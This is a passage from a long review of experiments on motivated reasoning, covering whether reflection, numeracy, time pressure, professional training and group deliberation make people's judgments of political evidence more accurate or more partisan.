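The refugee table showed that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees, and the quota table showed that companies with quotas had done worse. People who thought of themselves as Swedes more than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely to get the refugee table right. People who put equality above employers' free choice were 13 points less likely to get the quota table right. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about 18 points on refugees and 7.5 on quotas. It did not reliably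 change the gap between ideological groups on either topic, and if anything the gaps were smaller under pressure.

Strömbäck and colleagues also report that numeracy reduced bias on refugees and increased it on quotas, and conclude that the role of skill depends on the topic. But neither interaction was statistically significant (0.008 and −0.007, each with a standard error of 0.005), so their data are also consistent with numeracy making no difference on either topic.

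All three experiments support the claim that haste causes errors, but none shows that it causes partisanship. People with more time became more accurate without clearly becoming more even-handed. This is the equal-help pattern, found here in experiments that randomly assigned the time limit.

Deliberation had a different effect when people judged arguments instead of headlines or tables. Pennycook and colleagues describe another set of 2020 experiments, in which Bago's team asked participants to evaluate arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Those who deliberated more became more polarized, mainly because they gave more weight to their prior beliefs.

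The effect of a prompt to reflect also depends on its content. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 200 people each. Half the participants rated their confidence after every answer. Participants answered on a scale from −10 to 10, and the researchers squared each answer to measure how extreme it was.

| Task | Average squared answer without confidence ratings | Average squared answer with confidence ratings |
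|---|---|---|
| How much people liked paintings | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Agreement with general statements about life | 37.0 | 41.9 |
| Estimates of when paintings were made | 25.4 | 22.2 |

Asking people to rate their confidence made their tastes and opinions more extreme but their factual estimates less extreme. Double and colleagues suggest that people asked how sure they are of an opinion may commit to their first reaction, but may notice how little they know when the question is factual and hard.

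They describe the effect on opinions as polarization, but they measured how far individual answers were from the middle of the scale, not how far apart political groups were. None of the statements was political. The effects were small, with the typical answer about life moving from roughly 6.1 to 6.5 points from the middle. The three P values were between 0.039 and 0.046, so slightly different data could have made any of the results non-significant.

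Prompts that ask people to look for mistakes may work better. In the follow-up to the death penalty experiment, telling people to imagine the opposite result worked better. But prompts that only seem demanding can also fail. Double and colleagues cite a 2013 report that people became more moderate after trying to explain how a policy would work, but they also cite three failed preregistered attempts to replicate it.

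### How reflective people can be more accurate and more partisan

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that partisan bias about headlines grows with reflection. It pooled 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 people from 31 American headline experiments, and again separated sensitivity to truth from readiness to call a headline true.

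People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) were much better at telling true headlines from false ones. Sensitivity to truth averaged 1.19 and was 0.66 higher for each additional unit of CRT score on the model's scale. People were also more likely to believe congenial headlines, and this bias was larger among high scorers. It averaged 0.29 and was 0.16 higher for each additional unit (95% interval 0.09 to 0.24).

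These findings don't conflict, because a person can become better at telling true from false and also more lenient toward her own side. Based on the estimates, the table shows roughly how often two people would call a headline true, one with a CRT score half a unit above the average and the other half a unit below. In the team's 2022 experiment, a unit was two standard deviations.

| Headline | Lower CRT score | Higher CRT score |
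|---|---|---|
| True and congenial | 73% | 79% |
| True and uncongenial | 65% | 67% |
| False and congenial | 40% | 24% |
| False and uncongenial | 32% | 14% |

As Pennycook and Rand found, the higher scorer does better on all four kinds of headline and believes far fewer of the false stories that suit her side. But she also treats the two sides less equally. Her gap between congenial and uncongenial headlines is 12 points for true ones and 10 for false ones, compared with 7 and 8 for the lower scorer. Of her mistakes, 62% favor her side, compared with 56% of the lower scorer's.

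The higher scorer is about 12 points more accurate than the lower scorer on headlines where the correct verdict is congenial (those that are true and congenial or false and uncongenial), and about 9 points more accurate on the others. This result falls between two of the earlier patterns, equal help and help only when the correct verdict is congenial.

High scorers might have rationalized more, or they might simply have answered less randomly. Less random answers could explain why sensitivity and partisan bias both become about 1.8 times as large between the two people in the table, with sensitivity rising from 0.86 to 1.52 and bias from 0.21 to 0.37. Signal detection theory measures both quantities relative to the random variation in a person's judgments. Someone who reads each headline attentively will therefore score higher on both than someone who half reads it, even if the two give politics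 the same weight relative to truth. The pooled data can't show which explanation is right.

The 2022 time-pressure experiment provides weak evidence that people use extra thinking time to rationalize. Among people with unlimited time, high CRT scorers were more partisan in what they were ready to believe (an interaction of 0.11). This pattern was not detectable among people with a six-second limit, as one would expect if rationalizing takes time. The evidence is weak because the difference between the two conditions was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

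Sultan and colleagues advise caution about their result because the effect is small. Small studies could easily have missed it, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not explain why large ones did too. They also point out that congenial headlines may be more familiar, and that people tend to believe what they have seen before. Only six of the 31 experiments measured familiarity, so the main analysis did not account for it.

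### Where common knowledge runs out

Reflection is well suited to spotting fabricated headlines because ordinary readers often know enough to doubt them. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this is why reflection might help people with fake news but not with climate change, where even reflective people usually lack the training to assess the science. Someone who can't check a claim has to rely on her prior beliefs and the sources she trusts. A skilled reasoner can also find more to dispute in a policy argument than in a headline, because she can question the argument's assumptions, its evidence or the importance of its conclusion.

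Two further experiments by Pennycook and colleagues partly support this. Participants, 808 in one experiment and 911 in the other, rated their agreement with arguments for and against human-caused climate change on a 100-point scale. With ordinary instructions, people agreed more with congenial arguments than uncongenial ones. This gap was wider among those who got every CRT question right than among those who got none right, by an estimated 25 points in the first experiment and 32 in the second.

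The researchers told another group to view the arguments "through a political lens". The extra division among high scorers shrank to about 9 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second, although only the second reduction was statistically significant. Low scorers became more divided and high scorers less so. If reflective people were using their skill to defend their party, the instruction should have divided them more.

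Kahan's theory can explain the change among low scorers, who may not have noticed which side an argument favored until the researchers told them to think about politics. It doesn't explain why high scorers became less partisan. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have made people aware of their political biases, which they then suppressed.

These experiments had no right or wrong answers, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean worse reasoning. A person who knows a lot about the climate has good reason to agree strongly with some arguments and reject others. However, comparing two AI-written essays on gun control is closer to the task in these experiments than to spotting fabricated news. Reflective people's success with headlines is therefore weak evidence that they would judge such essays even-handedly.

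The numeracy replications showed that a contested topic alone is not enough to make bias increase with skill, although the tables in those studies had definite answers. Participants had more freedom in the 2026 experiments on communicating flawed evidence, where they could choose which flaws to mention, but bias did not increase with skill there either.

Moral disagreements may leave even more room for motivated reasoning, because two people can accept the same facts about abortion or immigration and still disagree about what is right. The headline and time-pressure experiments did not test such disagreements, which a reader cannot settle by noticing that a story is implausible.

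## 2019 to 2025: separating the wish to believe from prior belief

Most of the experiments described so far compare how people respond to conclusions that suit their politics and conclusions that don't. But a conclusion that conflicts with someone's politics usually also contradicts what they already thought likely, so they may distrust it only because they would be cautious about any surprising claim.

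Jonathan Koehler raised this problem in 1993, in a paper on prior beliefs and scientific judgments of evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argued that it often undermines the two standard experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same method to everyone but switch the result, as in the handgun experiment. In the other, they attribute the same information to different parties. Researchers intend to change only whether a person wants to accept the information, but switching the result also changes how well it fits her other beliefs, and switching the party also changes whether it comes from people she trusts. Random assignment can't separate these influences, because each switch changes both at once.

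*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) makes the same point about opinions on climate change. A skeptic who dismisses a scientific report and believes an article calling climate change a hoax may be accepting whatever supports the conclusion she wants. Or she may want the truth, but distrust scientists and trust the article's source. Her belief is the same either way, so nobody can tell from it how she got there.

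This ambiguity also affects claims about sophisticated people. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Knowledge seems to have made those Republicans more motivated, but they may simply have had less faith in climate scientists.

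*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) sets out Kahan's reply. He accepts that prior beliefs predict how people weigh political evidence, but he thinks the wish to agree with one's group causes both the beliefs and the weighing. If he is right, controlling for prior beliefs, as the 2023 replication of the handgun experiment did, also removes some of the effect of that wish. Statistical controls are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Several researchers have instead designed experiments in which prior beliefs should have a known effect, or none.

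### How far a reasonable person should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct change of belief for someone who wants only to be accurate. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 70% chance means odds of 7:3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

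Suppose people judging a claim see a signal, either "true" or "false", that is right two times in three. The signal "true" has a probability of 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The signal "false" has a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

| Belief before the signal | After "true" | After "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (odds of 7:3) | 82% (14:3) | 54% (7:6) |
| 30% (odds of 3:7) | 46% (6:7) | 18% (3:14) |

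After receiving the signal "true", someone who started at 70% is fairly confident of the claim, while someone who started at 30% still thinks it is probably false. Both have updated their beliefs correctly, but the gap between them has shrunk only from 40 points to 36.

The believer and the doubter should also disagree about whether the signal was right. The signal "true" is right exactly when the claim is true, so the believer should put the chance that it was right at 82% and the doubter at 46%. Many experiments on motivated reasoning, including Kahan's on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), ask people to rate evidence in roughly this way, and two honest people can give very different ratings.

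Outside the laboratory, people seldom know how reliable a source is, so they have to judge it partly by what it reports. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time, and it reports that the claim is true. The believer should raise her estimate that the source is good from 50% to 57%, and the doubter should lower hers to 40%. But the doubter should still raise her estimate of the claim itself, from 30% to 50%. Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers, who criticized the article about caffeine but raised their estimates of their own risk, may have been doing the same thing.

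### Comparing people's beliefs with the benchmark

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues tested whether reflective people come closer to this benchmark. They recruited 501 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them 16 claims from fact-checking websites. Half the claims favored each party, and half of each set were true. One false claim that favored Republicans was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charity.

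Participants rated the chance that each claim was true and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE. They knew this signal was right two times in three. After all 16 claims, they rated each one again, with no reminder of the signal or their earlier answer. The researchers calculated what the second rating should have been, given the first, and compared it with the actual rating. Participants also took a seven-item CRT.

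People with higher CRT scores ended up closer to the benchmark. The rank correlation between a person's score and her average distance from it was −0.20. In a second experiment, 1,004 people had to estimate for themselves how reliable the signals were, and the correlation was −0.18. Both correlations were much weaker (−0.06 and −0.07) when the researchers measured distance as a ratio instead of a difference. The link disappeared when the researchers hid the signals in a control study, so it did not arise merely because high scorers' answers drift less from one rating to the next.

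The results on political bias are less clear. The motivated-reflection hypothesis predicts that responses to favorable and unfavorable signals will diverge as CRT scores rise. They diverged in both experiments and on both measures of distance, with P values between 0.009 and 0.046. In the second experiment, high scorers moved further than low scorers after favorable signals (a coefficient of 1.50) but not reliably further after unfavorable ones (0.47).

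Tappin and colleagues nevertheless saw little evidence of magnified bias, because the high scorers responded about equally to the two kinds of signal. The difference came from the low scorers, who seemed to be biased against their own party. In the first experiment, they revised their beliefs too much after unwelcome signals and too little after welcome ones. The congeniality effect increases when people go from being biased against their own side to being unbiased, but Kahan had proposed that more reflective people are more biased in favor of their side.

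The low scorers' apparent bias against their party probably wasn't real. They more often changed their ratings in the opposite direction from the signal, which suggests that some of them had ignored or forgotten it. People tend to start with high ratings for claims that suit them, so careless second answers tend to lower those ratings. If that happened here, carelessness may have hidden some bias toward their own party among low scorers, and comparing them with high scorers can't clearly show whether reflection increases that bias.

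In the second experiment, participants also rated whether each signal was accurate. Tappin and colleagues say these ratings reproduced Kahan's finding that high scorers are the most politically divided in how they evaluate information. Yet the same people looked hardly partisan at all when they changed their beliefs. Both results can be true under Bayes' rule, because ratings of a signal should depend on prior beliefs, and careful people may apply theirs more consistently.

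The great advantage of the design is that it provides a correct answer that takes each person's prior belief into account. But it leaves out the content of political argument, because a skilled reasoner has nothing to dispute in a single word. The claims were also less entrenched than gun control or affirmative action, and Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that magnified bias might appear only on issues like those. The benchmark also takes each person's prior belief as given. If someone believed the claim about the Clinton Foundation because she disliked the Clintons, the "unbiased" answer would reflect that dislike.

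### Making prior beliefs irrelevant

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed messages from which people should learn nothing. In one question, he told participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. They had to give a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

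They then read that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants did not know which, and estimated the chance that it was True News.

Someone who has honestly named her midpoint thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below it, so to her, each source is equally likely to send either message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her trust in the message should not depend on its direction. This holds whatever she believed about crime beforehand, because the message is always relative to her own guess. If Republicans trust "greater than" more than "less than" on this question, Thaler concludes that they would like crime to have risen under Obama.

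Thaler analyzed the answers of 987 Americans, excluding those with no party preference from most analyses. People thought messages favoring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favoring the other party (standard error 0.6). Their trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The bias was clear on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Thaler found the bias again a year later in a preregistered replication.

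This is better evidence of a directional goal than most earlier experiments offer, but the effect is modest. If people's average trust was about 50%, a 9-point gap means that a welcome message multiplied the odds they gave to True News by about 1.2 and an unwelcome one divided them by 1.2. For comparison, a signal that is right two times in three should multiply or divide the odds by 2.

Even a modest bias can keep people wrong. On political topics, participants trusted Fake News more than True News because their initial errors tended to lie in the direction they preferred, and Fake News messages always pointed further in the direction of the error. Thaler also let half the participants revise their guesses, and they were more likely to move away from the average guess than toward it, so the messages pushed people apart even though they contained no information.

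The method depends on participants reporting their midpoints honestly. A participant who gave a respectable-sounding figure while privately expecting a worse one would have good reason to trust one message over the other. Thaler paid people for accurate guesses to discourage this, and he reports that misreporting caused by skewed beliefs does not explain the result. The greater weakness is that the task is unrealistic, since news does not normally arrive as a statement that the truth is higher than one's guess, from a source that is either always right or always wrong. Thaler found no sizable differences between demographic groups after accounting for party preference, but he did not test reflection or numeracy.

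In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided the influence of prior beliefs by using made-up groups instead of real political parties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave participants a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Across two experiments with 1,411 American adults, participants accepted statements that favored their own team more readily than statements that did not, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

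Because participants were randomly assigned to teams, the bias can't be explained by lifelong differences in the information each side had seen. But doubting Team Greece carries no social penalty, and a membership that lasts a few minutes is a weak stand-in for a political party. The experiments could therefore understate the bias in settings where people care more. They could also overstate it, because participants who knew little about Spanish Nobel laureates had little except their team to guide a guess, and some may have thought the researchers wanted them to favor it. Together with Thaler's results, the experiments make it hard to attribute all partisan bias to prior beliefs, but they leave open whether reflective people are more prone to the part that comes from wishes.

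### Judging a policy and arguing about it

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, where the correct likelihood ratio is unknown. They used the fact that the order of the evidence should not affect a person's final belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio, so even odds become 6:1 after ratios of 2 and 3, in either order. This holds even if one piece of information changes the meaning of the other, as long as the person ends up with both.

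Little and Nunnari predicted that a party's position would influence a supporter more if she learned it before reading the reasons for and against a policy. A supporter who wants to agree with her party can skim over unwelcome reasons only if she knows which ones are unwelcome as she reads. If she learns the party's position afterward, she could go back and reconsider the reasons, but that takes effort, and she may no longer remember them well.

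In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six proposals that American states had recently put to a public vote. One was a 2024 proposal in Colorado to introduce ranked-choice voting for several offices. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully name two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read one short reason for or against the proposal. The researchers randomly varied whether the names or the reason came first. Participants said how likely they would be to vote for the proposal before seeing either one, and again after seeing both.

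Little and Nunnari found several familiar signs of bias. People rated a reason about 10 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, if it agreed with their initial opinion. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other one raised their support by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading a favorable reason rather than an unfavorable one. But someone who sincerely thinks that her party backs good policies should respond in both ways. Little and Nunnari found no evidence of a wish to believe on the test that could distinguish it from such a prior belief.

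In the second study, Little and Nunnari did not tell participants which party supported each proposal. Another 1,500 people considered three proposals each and were randomly assigned to argue for or against each one. They could earn a bonus if the researchers found their argument more persuasive than another participant's. Before writing each argument, they read four short pieces of information about the proposal. In some cases they learned their side before reading, and in others afterward.

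The table shows the difference in final support, in percentage points, that the researchers estimated in each study.

| | Learned after the other information | Learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Own party endorses the proposal, compared with the other party | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Participant argues for the proposal, compared with against it | 7.1 | 11.8 |

Learning an endorsement early changed its effect by −0.8 points (standard error 0.9), while learning one's side early increased its effect by 4.7 points (standard error 1.3).

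The 7-point difference among people who learned their side late could mean that they persuaded themselves as they wrote, or that they wanted their answer to match their argument. Neither explains the additional 4.7 points very well, because everyone read the same mixture of information and wrote an argument. People seem to have read the information differently when they already knew which side they would argue.

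Little and Nunnari looked for signs of this while people were reading. They had asked participants for their opinion after each piece of information, and those who already knew their side drifted toward it. This drift accounted for about half of the additional gap. Participants were also slightly more likely to use a helpful piece of information in their argument if they had known it was helpful when they read it, but they did not reliably remember helpful information better. Little and Nunnari chose the tests of drift and use after the experiment. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with reading, because people who learned their side early shifted once when they learned it and again when they wrote, while the others could shift only once.

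The null result for parties is less decisive than its small margin of error suggests. Participants in that study were given only one reason, and a favorable reason produced about 5 points more support than an unfavorable one. Even if people who knew their party's position had ignored every unwelcome reason, the effect of the endorsement would have grown by only about 2.5 points. The data rule out an increase that large, but not one of up to about 1 point, so participants could have been ignoring as many as two in five unwelcome reasons. In the study of arguing, the four pieces of information together had an effect of about 10 points, so the maximum possible effect of selective reading was twice as large as in the party study.

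Neither party had a well-known position on the proposals, also. Little and Nunnari needed such proposals to vary the endorsements, but people may respond to their party differently on abortion or immigration. Thaler did find partisan bias on issues of that kind.

Still, the contrast suggests that the same reader might weigh reasons fairly when she has to reach a verdict and selectively when she has to defend one. In both studies the results varied little with people's party, strength of attachment to it or initial opinion, and Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than personal traits. They did not measure reflective capacity, so skilled reasoners may still read more selectively than others once they have a side to defend. The 2026 experiments on communicating flawed evidence give some reason to doubt this, since capable people there were no more selective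 than others.

Little and Nunnari suggest that if arguing produces the bias, ordinary voters may be less prone to it than politicians and activists, who spend much of their time making a case. They point out that most research has looked at voters. They also suggest that people might become less polarized if they practiced arguing against their own views. That fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for argument, although in Little and Nunnari's study a few minutes of arguing for an assigned side was enough to move people toward it, whether or not the side was right.

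### Whether motivated numeracy is motivated reasoning

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre object to the handgun experiment on different grounds. They accept for the sake of argument that numerate people showed more bias, and ask whether this bias, as Kahan and colleagues explain it, involves any motivated reasoning.

According to that explanation, numerate people check the table only when they dislike what it seems to show. Their wish gives them a reason to calculate, but they calculate just as they would for the skin cream. When they don't check, they do no further reasoning that a wish could distort. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre find that the explanation he and his colleagues offer involves motivation to reason, and perhaps motivation not to, but no reasoning of the kind he defines.

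They also find a gap in Kahan and colleagues' suggestion that numerate people don't check a welcome result because nothing threatens them. Many numerate people do check in the skin cream problem, where nothing threatens them either. They also can't be avoiding a threat they have recognized, since they would have to do the calculation to discover that the table contradicts their side. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may sense that a political table could contain bad news and prefer not to look. Alternatively, numerate people may be better informed and have good grounds for their prior beliefs, in which case they could reasonably doubt a table that contradicts those beliefs.

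So even a successful replication of the numeracy result would not show that people distort evidence to protect their identity. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, defends the broader claim that party loyalty motivates biased beliefs. According to Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, he thinks it is hard to design experiments that can identify such motives, and that progress requires a better theory of how attachment to a group leads to motivated reasoning.

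The objection is persuasive against Kahan's definition, but much of it does not apply to a broader one. If motivated reasoning includes the effect of a wish on how people seek evidence, then someone who checks only the results she dislikes is engaging in motivated reasoning, no matter how well she calculates. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre themselves note that a growing number of philosophers consider a belief unjustified if the person should have gathered easily available evidence against it. Someone who skips a short calculation because she likes her first answer seems to be a good example of a person with such a belief.

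### Why prior beliefs still matter to anyone who relies on a judge

Whether an error came from a wish or from a prior belief may not matter much to someone who has to rely on another person's verdicts. Druckman and McGrath stress that people can process information without a directional goal and still reach conclusions far from the evidence. In one study they describe, a video about a supposed climate conspiracy made liberals and conservatives less likely to believe in the scientific consensus, with similar effects on both groups. In other research, people believed more strongly in climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics.

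A judge with a mistaken prior belief can therefore be honest and still favor one side. If she gives a true claim a 30% chance and then sees one signal in its favor that is right two times in three, she is correctly applying Bayes' rule when she reports that the claim is probably false. If all the judges share her prior belief, averaging their verdicts will not remove the error.

The cause does matter for the remedy. Druckman and McGrath point out that a person who wants to be accurate may change her mind if the evidence comes from a source she finds credible, while someone with a directional goal may not. More evidence also helps the person who wants to be accurate. After five independent signals in favor of the claim, each right two times in three, someone who started at 70% should be at 99%, and someone who started at 30% should be at 93%. Someone who started at 30% and ignored every unwelcome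 signal would still be at 30%. Little and Nunnari therefore regard a bias that affects only prior beliefs as less of a problem in the long run. But the correction takes several pieces of evidence that both sides consider reliable, and someone rating a single study or essay has only one.

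## 2012 to 2026: trained judges and deliberating groups

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public who answered alone within a few minutes. Their answers are a poor guide to how people judge when they have training, time and someone to disagree with. Researchers have also tested professional philosophers, sitting judges, and voters who spent a long weekend discussing policy.

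### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

By the early 2010s, experiments had shown that irrelevant details can change people's judgments about hypothetical moral cases, but few participants had any training in philosophy. Some philosophers replied that experts would do better, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the "expertise defense".

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same dilemmas in different orders. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

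Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions in which expertise might help. Their second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people unless someone diverted it to a sidetrack, where it would kill one. They also read a version in which someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path or dropping a person through a trapdoor.

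Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as those of the other participants.

The study also tested framing, the effect of describing the same options in different words. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless the participant picks a program. One program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The percentages here combine this problem with a similar one about a nuclear accident. When the options mentioned how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they mentioned how many would die, 79% chose it. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

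Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants that they wanted "reflective, considered responses", asked them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first boxcar case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. The instructions changed some answers. Of the participants who received them, 39% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the rest. But the instructions did not detectably reduce the effects of order or framing in either group.

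The interval around the difference between philosophers and other academics rules out a framing effect more than about 15% smaller among philosophers, measured in log odds. The evidence on order is less precise. In one analysis the philosophers' order effect was somewhat smaller (P = 0.08), so training may help a little. But specialists in ethics tended to show a larger order effect than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two cases alike when diverting the boxcar came first and 56% did when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers.

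These studies show that training and an instruction to reflect can leave an error in place even when nobody wants to make it. They do not test whether reflection helps people defend a view they want to hold. Order and framing effects are not ideological biases, and no philosopher belongs to a side that benefits when the scenario about diverting the boxcar comes second. Philosophers also do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), according to earlier research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite. People do well on the CRT by noticing that their first answer fails a simple check. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved has no comparable check, because her answer looks sensible until she sees how she would have answered the other wording.

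Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instruction may have failed because it only suggested that other descriptions existed and left participants to think of them. The 1984 instruction, which succeeded, gave participants a specific alternative to imagine, a death penalty study with the opposite result.

The shift in principles is closer to the concern about rationalization. If a philosopher's verdict depends partly on the order of the cases, and she then adopts a principle that fits it, her reasoning makes a partly accidental verdict look considered. But the shift did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after one order and 62% after the other. Philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on which cases they had read. Other academics' views shifted in the same direction, but about half as much, and Schwitzgebel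 and Cushman did not show that the two groups differed.

### Judges and lawyers

Judges have a professional duty to ignore which side they like, and their training is largely in argument. If skill at argument increases bias, that training should make them more biased. They also seem more reflective than the public. In an earlier study, about 250 American state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the CRT, nearly twice the public's average.

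Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave two imaginary cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone took the role of a judge. Each case depended on how to interpret an ambiguous law, and the researchers varied a politically charged detail that was irrelevant to the law's meaning.

In one case, the law banned leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning center and said he did not know this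 was illegal. The center either offered abortion services or counseled women against abortion.

Members of the public ruled partly according to who was on trial. In the water case, 77% of hierarchical individualists, who favor social rank and limited government, found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the fence builders had. Among egalitarian communitarians, who favor equality and collective provision, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders.

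The table shows the congeniality effect for each group, which is how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values, averaged over the two cases.

| Group | Participants | Congeniality effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 284 | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | 253 | −5 (±12) |

The judges' figure is slightly negative, so if anything they leaned against their own values, but it is indistinguishable from zero. The 27-point difference between judges and the public (±14) is much too large to be chance. Judges could still have a small bias, since the interval extends to 7 points in favor of their own side. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the data were 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but only about three times as likely as if they had a 5-point bias.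 The evidence that lawyers are impartial is much weaker, since their data were only twice as likely if they had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias.

Kahan and colleagues explain the result with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". On this account, years of practice teach lawyers to recognize the kind of case and the facts that matter, much as a chess master recognizes a position, so they attend to the wording of the law before the defendant's identity can distract them. In Little and Nunnari's study, arguing for an assigned side made people read selectively. Lawyers argue for assigned sides throughout their careers, but in Kahan's study they had to give a verdict.

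The study did not randomly assign people to become judges, so the result could also reflect who enters the profession and who rises in it. The law students' intermediate score is consistent with an effect of training, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the public's score. The judges were volunteers, mostly recruited at judicial conferences, and they decided imaginary cases with no consequences.

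The cases may also have been easier for lawyers than they looked. In the leak case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation, whatever their values and whichever center received the information, while the public split almost evenly. Such a strong consensus leaves little disagreement for political values to explain. The experiment shows that judges agree when their training points to an answer, but it is weaker evidence about disputes in which the law leaves experts divided or requires them to weigh competing values.

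In an older study that Kahan and colleagues review, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Judges' political views did not predict whether they would admit the research as evidence, which is a technical question. But their views did predict whether they would treat it as decisive on whether the death penalty is constitutional, which is partly a moral question. Law students' views predicted both answers. Kahan and colleagues point out that a judge may legitimately draw on her values to interpret a constitution, so the pattern among judges is not clear evidence of bias.

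To test whether the judges' impartiality extended beyond legal questions, Kahan and colleagues also asked all participants to rate the dangers of things such as global warming and legal marijuana. Judges with different values disagreed about these risks, as the public did, and neither legal practice nor experience on the bench appeared to reduce the disagreement. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment protects people from bias only within their profession.

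That conclusion is plausible, but the two halves of the study measured different things. On the legal questions, the researchers changed an irrelevant detail and checked whether the verdicts changed. On the risks, they only asked for opinions, which can differ because people started with different beliefs or trust different sources. The judges were no closer to consensus about the climate than anyone else. It remains untested whether they would misread a table about handguns or correct for their politics as they did in the water case.

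### Groups that drift apart and groups that converge

Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people reason better in discussion with those who disagree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion among like-minded people often moves them further in the direction they already leaned, which he calls the law of group polarization.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the two causes Sunstein proposes for group polarization. One is the supply of arguments. If eight of ten members favor a tax cut, most of the arguments members hear will favor it, and even a person who weighs them fairly will move that way. The other is comparison with others. Members who want the group's approval adjust their positions once they see where everyone else stands, and doubters keep quiet.

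The supply of arguments could mislead even people who have no directional goal. It could also mislead reflective people, since someone who evaluates each argument perfectly still can't evaluate arguments that nobody raises.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed a kind of meeting, called "deliberative polling", that removes both causes. According to Colorado Politics (2026), he began work on it in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. They aim to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information and had heard the other side, which is close to what "considered judgment" means here.

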